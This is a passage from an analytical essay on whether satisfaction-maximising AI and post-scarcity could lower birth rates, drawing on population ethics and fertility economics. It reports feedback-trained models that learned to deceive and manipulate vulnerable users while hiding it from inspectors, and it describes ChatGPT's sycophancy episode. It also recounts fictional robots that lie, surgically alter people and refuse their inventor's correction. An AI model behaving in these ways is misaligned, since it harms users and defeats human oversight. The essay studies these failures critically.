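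A softer version makes the target one consideration among several. The machine might lose 5 points per living person for letting births fall below replacement. That has the same effect as adding 5 to x, so Plan B now wins once x exceeds 5. If people mind less than that, births still stop. The designers can raise the penalty, but a penalty high enough to prevent decline in every case works as an absolute requirement. If people with every opportunity to have children choose to have too few to replace themselves, either the population shrinks or somebody overrides or changes their choice.

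### Objectives that cannot satisfy everyone

Each of these objectives goes wrong somewhere, which suggests looking for a better formula. Parfit hoped that one existed and called it Theory X. Gustaf Arrhenius and others have since proved impossibility theorems, which show that certain sets of appealing principles cannot all be true together. Eckersley presents these theorems as a practical problem for AI. The simplest one he takes from Arrhenius works with four populations, to which the numbers here are an illustration:

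1. 1,000 people with a welfare of 90.
2. The same 1,000 people at 91, plus 99,000 others at 1.
3. 100,000 people at 2.
4. 100,000 people at 3.

The second population seems no worse than the first, because the original people gain and the others have lives worth living. The third seems at least as good as the second, because it is perfectly equal and its total is higher. The fourth is better than the third, because everybody is better off. But most people also think the first, with its 1,000 excellent lives, is at least as good as the fourth. A machine that gives every population a single score cannot match all four judgements, because the first three require the fourth population to score higher than the first.

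Greaves notes that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion would avoid all the theorems at once. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the disputed principles into a powerful machine while people disagree so deeply about them. Learning from human feedback does not solve the problem, because people asked to compare populations two at a time would give the same circular answers.

He proposes that the machine should be uncertain about its objective. It could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, in which case he proves that at least two pairs in the circle must stay unranked. Or it could attach probabilities to its judgements. In a circle of n steps, at least one principle would then have a 1/n or greater chance of being violated, which means at least a 25 per cent chance when there are four steps.

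A machine that is unsure which theory is true must still decide what to do about births. It could weigh the theories by how likely each is to be true. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that, as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the choice that is best on the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views improbable. In the example, Plan B is better by 790,000 points on the total view, while Plan A is better by 10,000 on the person-affecting view. If points on the two views are comparable, a machine that gave the total view a probability of only 1.3 per cent would choose Plan B. With a hundred later generations instead of ten, 0.13 per cent would be enough. This method would therefore bring back the total view's problems, including the replacement of people by digital minds.

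Eckersley also suggests that an uncertain machine could do nothing, ask people or investigate further. If births are already below replacement, doing nothing lets the decline continue. Asking people gives the decision to the living, who may not mind the decline. They could at least change their answer later, which no fixed formula allows. But if births stopped altogether, after about fifty years hardly any woman would be young enough to have a child without technical help.

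## Satisfying people's wants or changing them

Asking people what they want leaves the decision with them only if the machine has not influenced their answers. A machine built to raise satisfaction has an incentive to influence those answers, even if the population stays fixed and everyone agrees on whose welfare counts.

Suppose a machine scores each person by the share of their wants that are fulfilled. A man who wants ten things and has six of them scores 60 per cent. The machine could raise his score to 100 per cent by getting him the other four or by persuading him to stop wanting them. If it measures his satisfaction with a sensor, it could also make the sensor show 100 per cent while he still lacks four things he wants. A machine that chooses by score alone will use whichever method is easiest.

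Faking the sensor reading is a form of wireheading, which in people means producing the feeling of satisfaction directly, for example by stimulating the brain. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University found that rats would keep pressing a lever to send current into certain parts of their brains, and Olds later reported rates above 2,000 presses an hour. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain, who stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that such stimulation may cause craving more than pleasure. If so, a machine that treated lever-pressing as proof of happiness would misjudge even how its subjects felt.

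In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a wider failure he calls *perverse instantiation*, in which a machine meets the wording of its goal in a way its makers did not intend. His imagined machine, told to make people smile, paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. The machine may understand that its makers would object, but its goal is to produce smiles or happiness, not to do what they intended.

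These examples are dated in one respect, because a current language model asked to make somebody smile will tell a joke. It has learned what people usually mean. But a machine can understand an instruction and still do something else if that is what its training rewarded. Engineers often reward a machine for getting people's approval, which it can easily do in the wrong way.

### Is the feeling enough?

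If people wanted only to feel satisfied, nobody would have grounds to complain about the electrodes. Nozick's experience machine, which offers any experience a user likes and hides that it is unreal, tests whether people want anything more. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put the scenario to students in a 2014 study, 84 per cent refused to plug in.

They may have refused for reasons other than a preference for reality. Some people distrust machines, and most prefer the life they already know. Felipe De Brigard (2010) therefore asked small groups of students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. When he gave no details of the life outside, 46 per cent chose to stay. When the life outside was a prison cell, 87 per cent did. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29 per cent said they would use the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave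 similar experiences without cutting them off from the world so completely.

These results weaken Nozick's argument, since part of the refusal seems to come from habit and dislike of the equipment. But they don't make felt satisfaction a good target. In De Brigard's version with no details, about half the students would have left a pleasant life simply because it was unreal. A machine that plugged everybody in would act against these people's wishes, and its satisfaction score would not reflect this because they would be content once inside.

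### Williamson's humanoids

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", a machine first satisfies people and then alters them. *Astounding Science Fiction* published the story in July 1947, and Robert Silverberg later reprinted it in *Men and Machines*.

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. On his way home, he finds a new shop run by small, graceful black robots called humanoids, all controlled by one brain on the planet Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer each household a free trial and ask owners to sign over their property in return for permanent service. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work. The bank refuses Underhill another loan and threatens him with bankruptcy, and he soon loses his business.

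His wife, Aurora, is delighted at first because the humanoids do all the housework. Then they stop her from cooking, because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. They take her sewing needles and her car. They remove her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, and her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. Her son, Frank, loses his football and skates. The humanoids let her daughter, Gay, play the violin, but they are such good teachers that she gives up, knowing she will never play as well as they do.

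The family's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids. One of his discoveries had led to a war that ruined Wing IV, so he built machines that nobody could use for war or crime, and made their directive impossible to alter. He was pleased with them until a man broke into his office to kill him. The humanoids took the man away for brain surgery. When Sledge next saw him, the man was grinning in bed and whispering that he liked the humanoids because they made men happy.

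Sledge then toured the planet to find out why anyone would hate him. The humanoids had banned scientific research and most active sports. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex and kept anything lethal out of reach, so that people could not even kill themselves. They had used surgery, drugs and hypnosis on many of those who were still unhappy. When Sledge tried to rewrite the directive so that people could take risks, the humanoids put him on a ship and told him never to come back.

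In the garage flat, Sledge and Underhill build a weapon to destroy the central brain from 109 light-years away, but it fails. The humanoids have known about it all along and let the men finish because they want its power source. When Sledge collapses, they refuse to treat him until he gives up the exemption from their care that he once built into them, which he does. The next day he is cheerful, with bandages round the back of his head. A humanoid says it has removed a brain tumour that made him imagine he had invented the humanoids and disliked them. Underhill knows this is a lie. As a humanoid drives him home, he tells it that he is perfectly happy and that it won't need to operate on him.

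The humanoids begin by giving people what they want, but their own bans then cause most of the unhappiness. If people had to stay unhappy, that would count against the bans, and the humanoids would have to weigh the pleasure of football against the risk of a broken leg. They don't have to weigh the two because, if a ban makes a boy miserable, surgery can make him cheerful again.

Underhill's last answer also shows why reports of satisfaction are poor evidence once people face consequences for saying they are unhappy. In a survey of Two Rivers, almost everyone would claim to be happy, some because they had had the operation and others because they feared it.

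The word "obey" in the directive gives people little protection. A humanoid agrees to call a doctor when Underhill orders it to, but none will obey an order that threatens the directive. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* compares the story with Asimov's robot stories, which had made helpful robots familiar to the magazine's readers by 1947. Williamson took the helpful robot's duty to prevent harm to an extreme instead of returning to the older hostile robot. In a 1991 interview, he traced the story's mood to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib too long.

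"With Folded Hands" shows that people's lives can go badly wrong under a machine devoted to their happiness even if the population stays the same. The Underhills have two children, and Williamson doesn't suggest that later couples will have fewer. The directive could affect births too, though Williamson never draws that conclusion. In 1947, childbirth killed more than one American mother for every thousand babies born. Robots that confiscate skates because they are dangerous would have a strong reason to forbid pregnancy, and they can already make people stop minding such restrictions.

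Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* (1949) reverses the moral of the earlier story. John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, wanted the humans to develop psychic powers in response to the robots. In the novel, a scientist named Clay Forester joins a group of psychics to fight them, but he loses, and by the end he believes the robots benefit humanity. Kirkus Reviews calls the novel more hopeful than the story. But the machines alter Forester's mind before he changes his opinion, so his approval is no better evidence that they are good for people than Sledge's smile in the hospital.

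### Lem's perfect order

In Stanisław Lem's story about the twenty-fourth voyage of the space traveller Ijon Tichy, a machine aims for order instead. The bibliographic page *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* traces the story to a 1954 Polish collection. It belongs to Lem's *Star Diaries*, but the English translation is in *Memoirs of a Space Traveler*.

Tichy lands on a planet where he finds shining discs laid out in neat patterns, and one of the last inhabitants explains how they got there. Factory owners had installed machines that needed no workers. Goods piled up, but the workers had no wages to buy them with and began to starve. The rulers would not interfere with the owners' property, because that would violate the owners' freedom. Instead they built a machine to bring perfect order to the planet and included the word "voluntary" in its name. The machine turned the inhabitants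 into discs, which it could arrange far more neatly than people.

Lem's machine is an example of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. The inhabitants wanted an end to hunger and unrest, and they asked for order because they assumed it would bring both. The discs are orderly, and none of them is hungry or out of work. But the machine makes nobody happier, even in a false way, since a disc presumably feels nothing. The population disappears because the machine does away with living people, not because births fall.

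The planet already produced enough for everyone, so the rulers could have simply shared out the goods. They were unwilling to make that decision themselves, so they gave the machine a vague goal. A government with a falling birth rate could make the same mistake if it wanted to avoid arguing about housing or parental leave and asked a machine for a contented population instead.

### What it costs to satisfy a wish for a child

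A wish for a family is among the wishes that could take a machine the most work to satisfy. If a woman wants a child, the machine may have to help her find a partner, treat her infertility and build her a house. If a household robot then helps for 16 hours a day until the child is 18, it works for about 105,000 hours. A persuasive machine companion that talked to her for an hour a week could talk her out of the idea in a year, using 52 hours. If both methods raised her satisfaction equally, persuasion would take about 1/2,000 as many hours.

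Post-scarcity narrows the gap in cost between satisfying a want and removing it, because robot hours would cost very little. But machines cannot make a willing human partner for a woman who wants one. A partner has wants of his own, and may prefer to live somewhere else or to have no children. The machine would have to satisfy both people to grant her wish, but would only have to deal with her to remove it.

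Measuring satisfaction as a feeling adds a further bias. In 2004, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 909 working women in Texas to rate how they had felt during each of the previous day's activities. The women rated looking after their children below watching television, shopping and cooking. Many parents would still say that their children matter more to them than television. A machine that measured welfare by hourly mood would leave out that judgement and rate an evening without children as an improvement.

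Removing a wish is also harder to detect than failing to grant it. If the machine tries to help and fails, the woman is disappointed and can complain. She has no reason to complain if it removes the wish, because she no longer wants anything she lacks. Neither her satisfaction score nor her later answers would reveal the change. Someone would need a record of what she wanted beforehand and a reason to treat it as important.

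People can give up a wish without being worse off. The Stoics taught people to want only what was in their power, and a couple who cannot conceive may be glad of a counsellor who helps them build a good life without children. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster distinguishes deliberate changes like these from that of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, and only because the grapes are out of reach. A machine could help with either kind of change. The couple knew what they were asking the counsellor for, but the woman with the persuasive companion may have thought she was just having a conversation.

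### Machines trained on approval

Companies already train chatbots partly on signs of human satisfaction, and the results resemble the fiction in a small way. The training rewards the kinds of reply that people rate highly, and the ratings can come from paid reviewers or from users who press a thumbs-up button.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earns reward. The reward was based on feedback from users simulated by other software. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In a simulated therapy session, one encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly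 with everyone else.

Targeting of this kind is hard to catch. An inspector who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users, and so no manipulation. Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and using a second model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler. The experiment is now old and used small models with invented users, so it shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often real products manipulate people.

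A real product did something milder the following spring. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and the company relied on those results.

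Optimising for approval pushed the model towards flattery. The standard tests did not detect it, but the public complained and the company reversed the change within a week. However, the flattery was so obvious that people mocked it, and a milder version might have stayed in use.

Several newer studies test whether people recognise the milder kind and reject it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the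 replies higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable ones made their views more extreme and more certain. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, so they were unlikely to correct for the effect.

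Both studies used conversations set up for research, but in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used an AI system to pick out those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to others. Where there were signs that users had acted on the advice or adopted the chatbot's moral judgements, their ratings were lower than usual, which suggests that some later regretted doing so.

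People like agreement, and its harm is hard to see at the time, but none of this shows that they want worse judgement. A training process that learns only from ratings given at the time cannot distinguish between the two. The studies also provide little direct evidence about having children, since none followed users long enough to see whether a chatbot had changed what they wanted from life. Someone who complains about her boyfriend to an assistant that always takes her side may be quicker to leave him, which could lower births without anyone intending it, but no study has measured such an effect.

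### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* contains the best-known reply to these problems. He thinks the mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective. Instead, a machine should aim to fulfil people's preferences, but start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before it acted and to let people switch it off, because it would learn more about their preferences from an objection.

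Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine is deciding whether to talk a woman out of wanting a child. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that doing so would improve her life by 50 points and a 40 per cent chance that it would worsen her life by 50.

- If it goes ahead, the expected gain is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 points.
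- If it does nothing, the gain is 0.
- If it asks her first, and she refuses whenever the change would be bad for her, the expected gain is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points.

Asking is worth 20 points more than going ahead, even though the machine thinks she would probably benefit. The advantage shrinks if she sometimes misjudges her own interests. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 30 − 50*e* points, so it remains the best choice if she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain that the change would be good for her, because then it has nothing to learn from her answer.

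Williamson's humanoids lack this uncertainty. They treat the attempt on Sledge's life as a security problem and guard the directive more closely. One of Russell's machines would treat the attack as evidence that it had misunderstood what people want. If its inventor tried to allow people more freedom, it would learn from him rather than treat him as a danger.

The proposal would also help with Bostrom's examples. People try hard to avoid having their faces paralysed, and a machine that learned from their behaviour would soon work out that they don't want permanent grins. A wish for children would be harder to infer, because people who want a family but cannot afford one use contraception, as do people who don't want one. The machine would have to ask, or to watch what people did once housing and childcare were cheap.

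### When the machine changes the answer

The off-switch calculation assumes that the woman has one set of preferences, which the machine only has to discover. But talking to the machine may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll, Russell and three colleagues, shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a machine for influencing people in ways they would not want. Russell had raised the problem in *Human Compatible*, without claiming to have solved it.

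The difficulty is deciding which preferences should count. Suppose the woman's life has the following scores when judged by what she wants now and by what she would want if the machine had removed her wish for a child.

| What the machine does | Judged by her present wants | Judged by her wants after the wish has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her to have a child | 80 | 60 |
| Leaves her alone, childless | 40 | 85 |
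| Removes the wish | 30 | 85 |

A machine could judge each outcome by the wants she would have in it. Helping her then scores 80, leaving her alone scores 40 and removing the wish scores 85, so the machine removes the wish. Satisfaction scores normally work this way, because they record whatever people feel or want at the time.

The machine could instead judge everything by what she wants now, and so help her to have a child. But the same rule would bind people to their early opinions. If she had decided at twenty that she never wanted children, the machine would still be working from that decision when she was thirty-five, and would count any change of mind as a failure. People learn as they get older, and many are glad that nobody held them to what they wanted at twenty.

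A more cautious rule would allow the machine to act only if the result scored at least as high as leaving her alone under both her present and her altered wants. It could not remove her wish for a child, because under her present wants that scores 30, and leaving her alone scores 40. It also could not help her have a child, because under her altered wants that scores 60, and leaving her alone scores 85. So the machine would do nothing, and she would stay childless and unhappy because of wants she will never have.

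Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. Each either permits influence that people would not want or makes the machine too cautious to be useful, and they conclude there may be no straightforward solution. A designer could ask people what kinds of influence they accept, and many would allow advice but forbid secret persuasion. The machine could influence those opinions too, but a rule against deception would at least forbid the humanoids' story about the tumour.

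Having a child also changes what people want. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot fully know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and that it may alter what they care about most. A woman who never wanted a baby may love the one she has and be unable to wish she hadn't had it. A machine with a target for births could exploit this by pushing reluctant people into parenthood and citing their later feelings as justification. But later approval doesn't justify creating a wish for children if it doesn't justify removing one.

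Carroll and colleagues also consider limiting how far ahead a machine plans. A machine that plans only to the end of a conversation has less to gain from changing what a woman will want in ten years, though it could still flatter her today. It would also have little reason to help her build a family, which might take ten years.

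## Whether abundance and automation lower births

The third premise of the argument about extinction by contentment assumes that satisfied people would have too few children even if no machine talked them out of wanting a child. Nobody has observed a post-scarcity society, but there is evidence from rich countries, from people who suddenly receive money and from places where robots have replaced workers.

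### How far births have fallen

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's total fertility rate at about 2.25 in 2024, less than half its level in the early 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, and nearly a fifth were below 1.4. The figures in the table come from the United Nations and national statistical offices.

| Place | Total fertility rate | Year |
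|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | about 0.7 | 2025 |
| South Korea | 0.80 | 2025 |
| Singapore | 0.87 | 2025 |
| China | about 1.0 | 2024 |
| Ukraine | about 1.0 | 2024 |
| Finland | 1.25 | 2024 |
| Sweden | 1.43 | 2024 |
| United States | 1.6 | 2024 |
| World | 2.25 | 2024 |
| Israel | 2.9 | 2024 |
| Chad | about 6 | 2024 |

At South Korea's fertility rate, each generation would be less than two-fifths the size of the one before. The rate was even lower in 2023, at 0.72, but rose slightly after marriages increased. In Taiwan, births fell by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025. Most countries already meet the depopulation scenario's condition on births, although no machine supplies everything their people want.

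### Wealth and contentment

Rich countries generally have fewer births than poor ones, but satisfaction may not be the reason, because other things also change as a country gets richer. Fewer children die, so parents who want two grown-up children no longer need to have five. Children go to school instead of working, pensions replace support from sons and daughters, contraception becomes reliable, and more women have careers. All of these changes could lower births even if people were miserable. Thailand is much poorer than the United States but has a lower fertility rate, and comfort is not a plausible explanation for Ukraine's low rate.

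Happiness rankings don't fit the premise well either. Finland came first in the *World Happiness Report* every year from 2018 to 2025 and has a low birth rate. But South Korea, with a much lower birth rate, came 58th in 2025, and Israel, with a high one, came eighth. Worldwide, happier countries tend to have lower birth rates, but they also tend to be richer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of happiness from the effects of everything that comes with wealth.

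Following individuals over time is more informative. In *Happy People Have Children* (2016), Sophie Cetre, Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik used a long-running German survey that interviews the same people every year, and found that happier people were more likely to go on to have a child, the opposite of what the premise predicts. Happiness may not be the cause, since a good relationship could make someone both happier and more likely to become a parent. But if contentment strongly discouraged people from having children, the survey should have shown signs of it.

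Many people also say they are having fewer children than they want. The United Nations Population Fund surveyed about 14,000 adults in 14 countries for its 2025 report, *The Real Fertility Crisis*. Thirty-nine per cent said money had limited or would limit the size of their family. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because much poorer generations had larger families. Still, these respondents did not say they were too satisfied to want children.

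### What an hour with a child costs

Economists have an explanation for falling births that doesn't involve contentment. It goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s and runs as follows:

1. Raising a child takes time that a parent could otherwise spend earning money. Suppose it takes 5,000 hours of paid work.
2. A parent who earns $10 an hour gives up $50,000. One who earns $40 an hour gives up $200,000.
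3. Higher pay also makes parents richer, which by itself would lead them to have more children, as it leads them to buy bigger houses.
4. If the higher cost of time outweighs the extra income, births fall as wages rise, even though nobody likes children any less.
5. Parents may also spend more on each child's education, which makes another child more expensive still.

The account has become less accurate for rich countries. In *The Economics of Fertility: A New Era* (2022), Matthias Doepke and colleagues point out that among rich countries, those with more women in work used to have fewer births, but by about 2000 they tended to have more. Where parents can buy good childcare, an extra child takes fewer of their working hours, so a high wage deters them less from having one.

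This account implies that post-scarcity should raise births, a consequence missing from the stories. If machines end paid work, a parent who stays at home gives up no pay, so the cost in the second step disappears. If machines also make everyone richer, the third step still favours larger families.

Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works this out in a mathematical model of an economy in which wages, savings and births all adjust to one another. Parents divide their time between paid work and children, and also save for retirement. In the model's standard version, the number of children per household is

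n = (1 + d/w) / (κ × (2 + βγ))

Here w is the full-time wage and d is income from sources other than work, such as dividends. κ is the share of a parent's time that each child takes, which Wabenga Yango sets at 0.195. The term βγ, about 0.89, is the weight people give to their retirement, and it rises if they expect to live longer. The table shows the formula's results as d grows relative to w.

| Other income, compared with the full-time wage | Children per household |
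|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| 13% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 3.5 |
| 189% | 5.1 |

In this model, if people live on wages alone, their wage level doesn't affect births, because a pay cut reduces parents' income and the earnings they give up to raise children in the same proportion. Births rise only if other income grows faster than wages. A family whose wages disappeared would therefore have more children if it owned a share of the machines, but not otherwise.

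In the last row, parents stop working and spend all their time on their five children. This is hard to believe, and it happens because the model lets people spend time only on work or children. It leaves out playing games, travelling and seeing friends, which would be the main alternatives to raising a child in a post-scarcity world.

Wabenga Yango also simulates a small, temporary improvement in AI. Output rises by about 0.11 per cent and wages by 0.027 per cent, while births rise only slightly. A small improvement in longevity has a larger effect, lowering births by about 0.2 per cent, because people save more for a longer retirement and spend less time on children. That effect might not occur under post-scarcity, since nobody would need to save for old age if machines provided for it.

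The result for AI depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is higher the more easily AI can replace workers. Wabenga Yango sets it at 2. Above about 3, AI lowers wages instead of raising them, and the small rise in births disappears or reverses. The stories all assume machines that can replace workers almost completely, so they correspond to a high elasticity, where the model gives the least support for a rise in births.

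The paper attributes the rise in births to higher wages, but this seems inconsistent with its own formula. A higher wage alone reduces d/w and therefore lowers births, so the rise must come from dividends. The model also turns every child into a future household, so two children per household would double the population each generation. It contains no data on actual families. It helps show how the cost of time works, but it isn't useful for predicting how many children people will have.

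The idea was partly tested when machines took over much of the housework in the twentieth century. Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Guillaume Vandenbroucke argued in *The Baby Boom and Baby Bust* (2005) that washing machines, refrigerators and other appliances helped cause the American baby boom by making children less work. Martha Bailey and William Collins (2011) checked this against county records and found that births had not risen more where appliances spread faster. The Amish, who used few modern appliances, had a baby boom too. Saving parents' time may have helped, but it doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

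### Why births might stay low without paid work

Parents can use up the time they save by doing more for each child. Using time diaries from 11 Western countries, Giulia Dotti Sani and Judith Treas (2016) found that mothers' average daily childcare rose from 54 minutes in 1965 to 104 in 2012, and fathers' from 16 minutes to 59, while families became smaller and many more mothers took jobs. If parenting standards keep rising, a household robot could take over the laundry and leave parents just as busy, because they would feel obliged to spend the time coaching, playing and supervising.

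Some of this effort is competitive. In South Korea, about four in five schoolchildren have private lessons, largely to compete with one another. Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum (2024) built a model in which parents care how their child's education compares with that of other children. They estimated that South Korea's fertility would be 28 per cent higher if parents did not make this comparison. This would have raised the 2023 rate from 0.72 to about 0.92 children per woman, still far below replacement.

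Machines can't give everyone a place at the best university, because only so many people can have one. Abundance could therefore leave this kind of competition unchanged, or make it worse by giving parents more time and money to compete with. But South Korean parents pay for lessons partly because a good degree leads to a good job, and that reason would disappear if nobody needed a job. It's unclear whether parents would then relax or find something else to compete over, though aristocrats who didn't need to work have historically cared a great deal about rank.

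Leisure also competes with children for time, since a person without a job still has only 24 hours a day. If entertainment improves quickly, having a child could mean giving up more enjoyment than before, even if it no longer means giving up any pay. This would be a form of the premise that satisfied people have too few children, but the cause would be the appeal of other activities, not satisfaction in general.

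Changing priorities may already matter more than money. In *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession* (2022), Melissa Kearney, Phillip Levine and Luke Pardue tried to explain why American births per 1,000 women of childbearing age fell by about a fifth between 2007 and 2020. They found that none of the factors they examined, including rents, childcare costs, student debt and contraception, explained much of the decline. They suggested that more recent generations have different aims for their lives. They reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations, so it doesn't identify what changed those aims.

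### What people do with extra money

A lottery is a good way to study the effect of extra money because chance decides who gets it. A prize also makes people richer without changing the pay they lose by taking an hour off work, so the two effects can be separated.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families*, followed about 77,000 Swedes who were 18 to 44 when they entered one of several lotteries. They compared people who had the same chance of winning each amount, so any later difference between them should be due to the money. They used government records to count marriages, divorces and births for up to ten years.

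A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, led to an average of 0.033 extra children over ten years, or about three for every hundred winners. The margin of error puts the effect between roughly zero and 0.07. Male winners had 0.056 more children, an increase of about 14 per cent. The estimate for women was also positive, but neither it nor the difference between men and women was large enough to distinguish from zero.

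Part of the effect on men came through marriage. Winning a million kronor made unmarried men about 30 per cent more likely to marry within five years, and the effect seemed concentrated among men with lower incomes. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that marriage accounts for 20 to 40 per cent of the additional births. For married women, the clearest effect was that the risk of divorce nearly doubled in the first two years, perhaps because the money let them leave marriages that were already failing.

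Lottery studies elsewhere also suggest that wealth raises births, although the effects are modest. Cesarini and colleagues combined their results with studies from the United States and Taiwan and found that winning $100,000 led to about one extra child per hundred winners within five years. The American study on its own found almost no change. Winners of an 1832 land lottery in Georgia received plots worth about five years of a labourer's wages and went on to have an average of 0.18 more children than those who won nothing.

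These results are evidence against the idea that abundance discourages people from having children. They also suggest that money alone would not return Sweden's fertility rate to the replacement level of 2.1, which is about 0.67 above the current rate. If every prize had the same effect, closing the gap would take about 20 prizes of a million kronor per person, or $2.8 million per person in total. This calculation is crude because the study didn't measure lifetime fertility and such large sums might have a different effect.

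The effect could be smaller still if everyone became rich together. A man who wins the lottery becomes richer than other men, which may be why he finds a wife. Giving every man the same prize would not help any of them marry if women care about a man's rank, but it would help many if women care about whether he can support a family. The Swedish data cannot show which explanation is right.

Alaska is a partial example of making everyone richer at once. Since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. The amount varies from year to year for reasons largely unrelated to the state's economy or to what residents do.

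In *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, Cowan and Douds (2022) used this variation in Alaska's dividend to estimate its effect on births. They estimated that two years of average payments, rather than the smallest payments, would raise births from 80.0 to 86.5 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, or by about 8 per cent. The effect was largest for first births and stronger among poorer people. From 1982 to 1988, the dividend's early years, Alaskan births were also about 13 per cent higher than trends in other states would suggest.

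Some of these births may have come earlier than they otherwise would have, without increasing the number of children women eventually had. Cowan and Douds measured changes one and two years after payment, which is too soon to tell. Children also receive the dividend, which their parents collect, so a couple who have a baby get an extra payment every year. Alaska's scheme therefore partly rewards people for having children, as an ordinary child benefit does.

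Neither the lottery nor the dividend ended work. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Notowidigdo and Ostling, 2015) estimated that Swedish winners earned about 11 cents less over their lifetimes for each extra dollar they won. Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*. Most recipients still gave up pay when they spent time with a child, so these studies don't test what happens when that cost disappears.

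### What happens when robots take the jobs

Studies of industrial robots come closer to the world of *R.U.R.*, because they look at places where machines have replaced workers. In *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, first circulated in 2021, Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella compared local labour markets in the United States. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its initial mix of industries, so an area full of car factories counted as far more exposed than one that relied on tourism.

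Robots reduced the gap between men's and women's earnings, mainly by hurting men's prospects. In areas more exposed to robots, more couples divorced or lived together without marrying. For a typical difference in exposure, births to married women fell by about 12 per cent and births to unmarried women rose by about 15 per cent. Alquist's claim that women would refuse superfluous men is therefore partly right about marriage, but the overall fertility rate did not change.

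Anna Matysiak, Daniela Bellani and Honorata Bogusz (2023) studied regions of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*. Robots tended to lower births in heavily industrial regions and in those with less educated populations or less advanced technology. Births sometimes rose in prosperous, well-educated regions. This pattern suggests that automation discourages people from having children where it threatens their livelihoods, but not where they can move into better jobs.

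Research on job loss has produced mixed results. Cesarini and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of changes in income or wealth, most of which relied on job losses. Men generally had more children when their income rose. Many of the studies found the opposite for women, consistent with the idea that children cost a well-paid woman more in lost earnings. But Kristiina Huttunen and Jenni Kellokumpu (2016) found that Finnish women who lost their jobs had about three fewer children per hundred women, mainly because highly educated women had fewer. Men's job losses did not affect completed family size, even though they cost families much more money. A woman who has just lost her job has more time for a baby, but she may delay having one until her career is secure again.

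| Evidence | What changed | Effect on births | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
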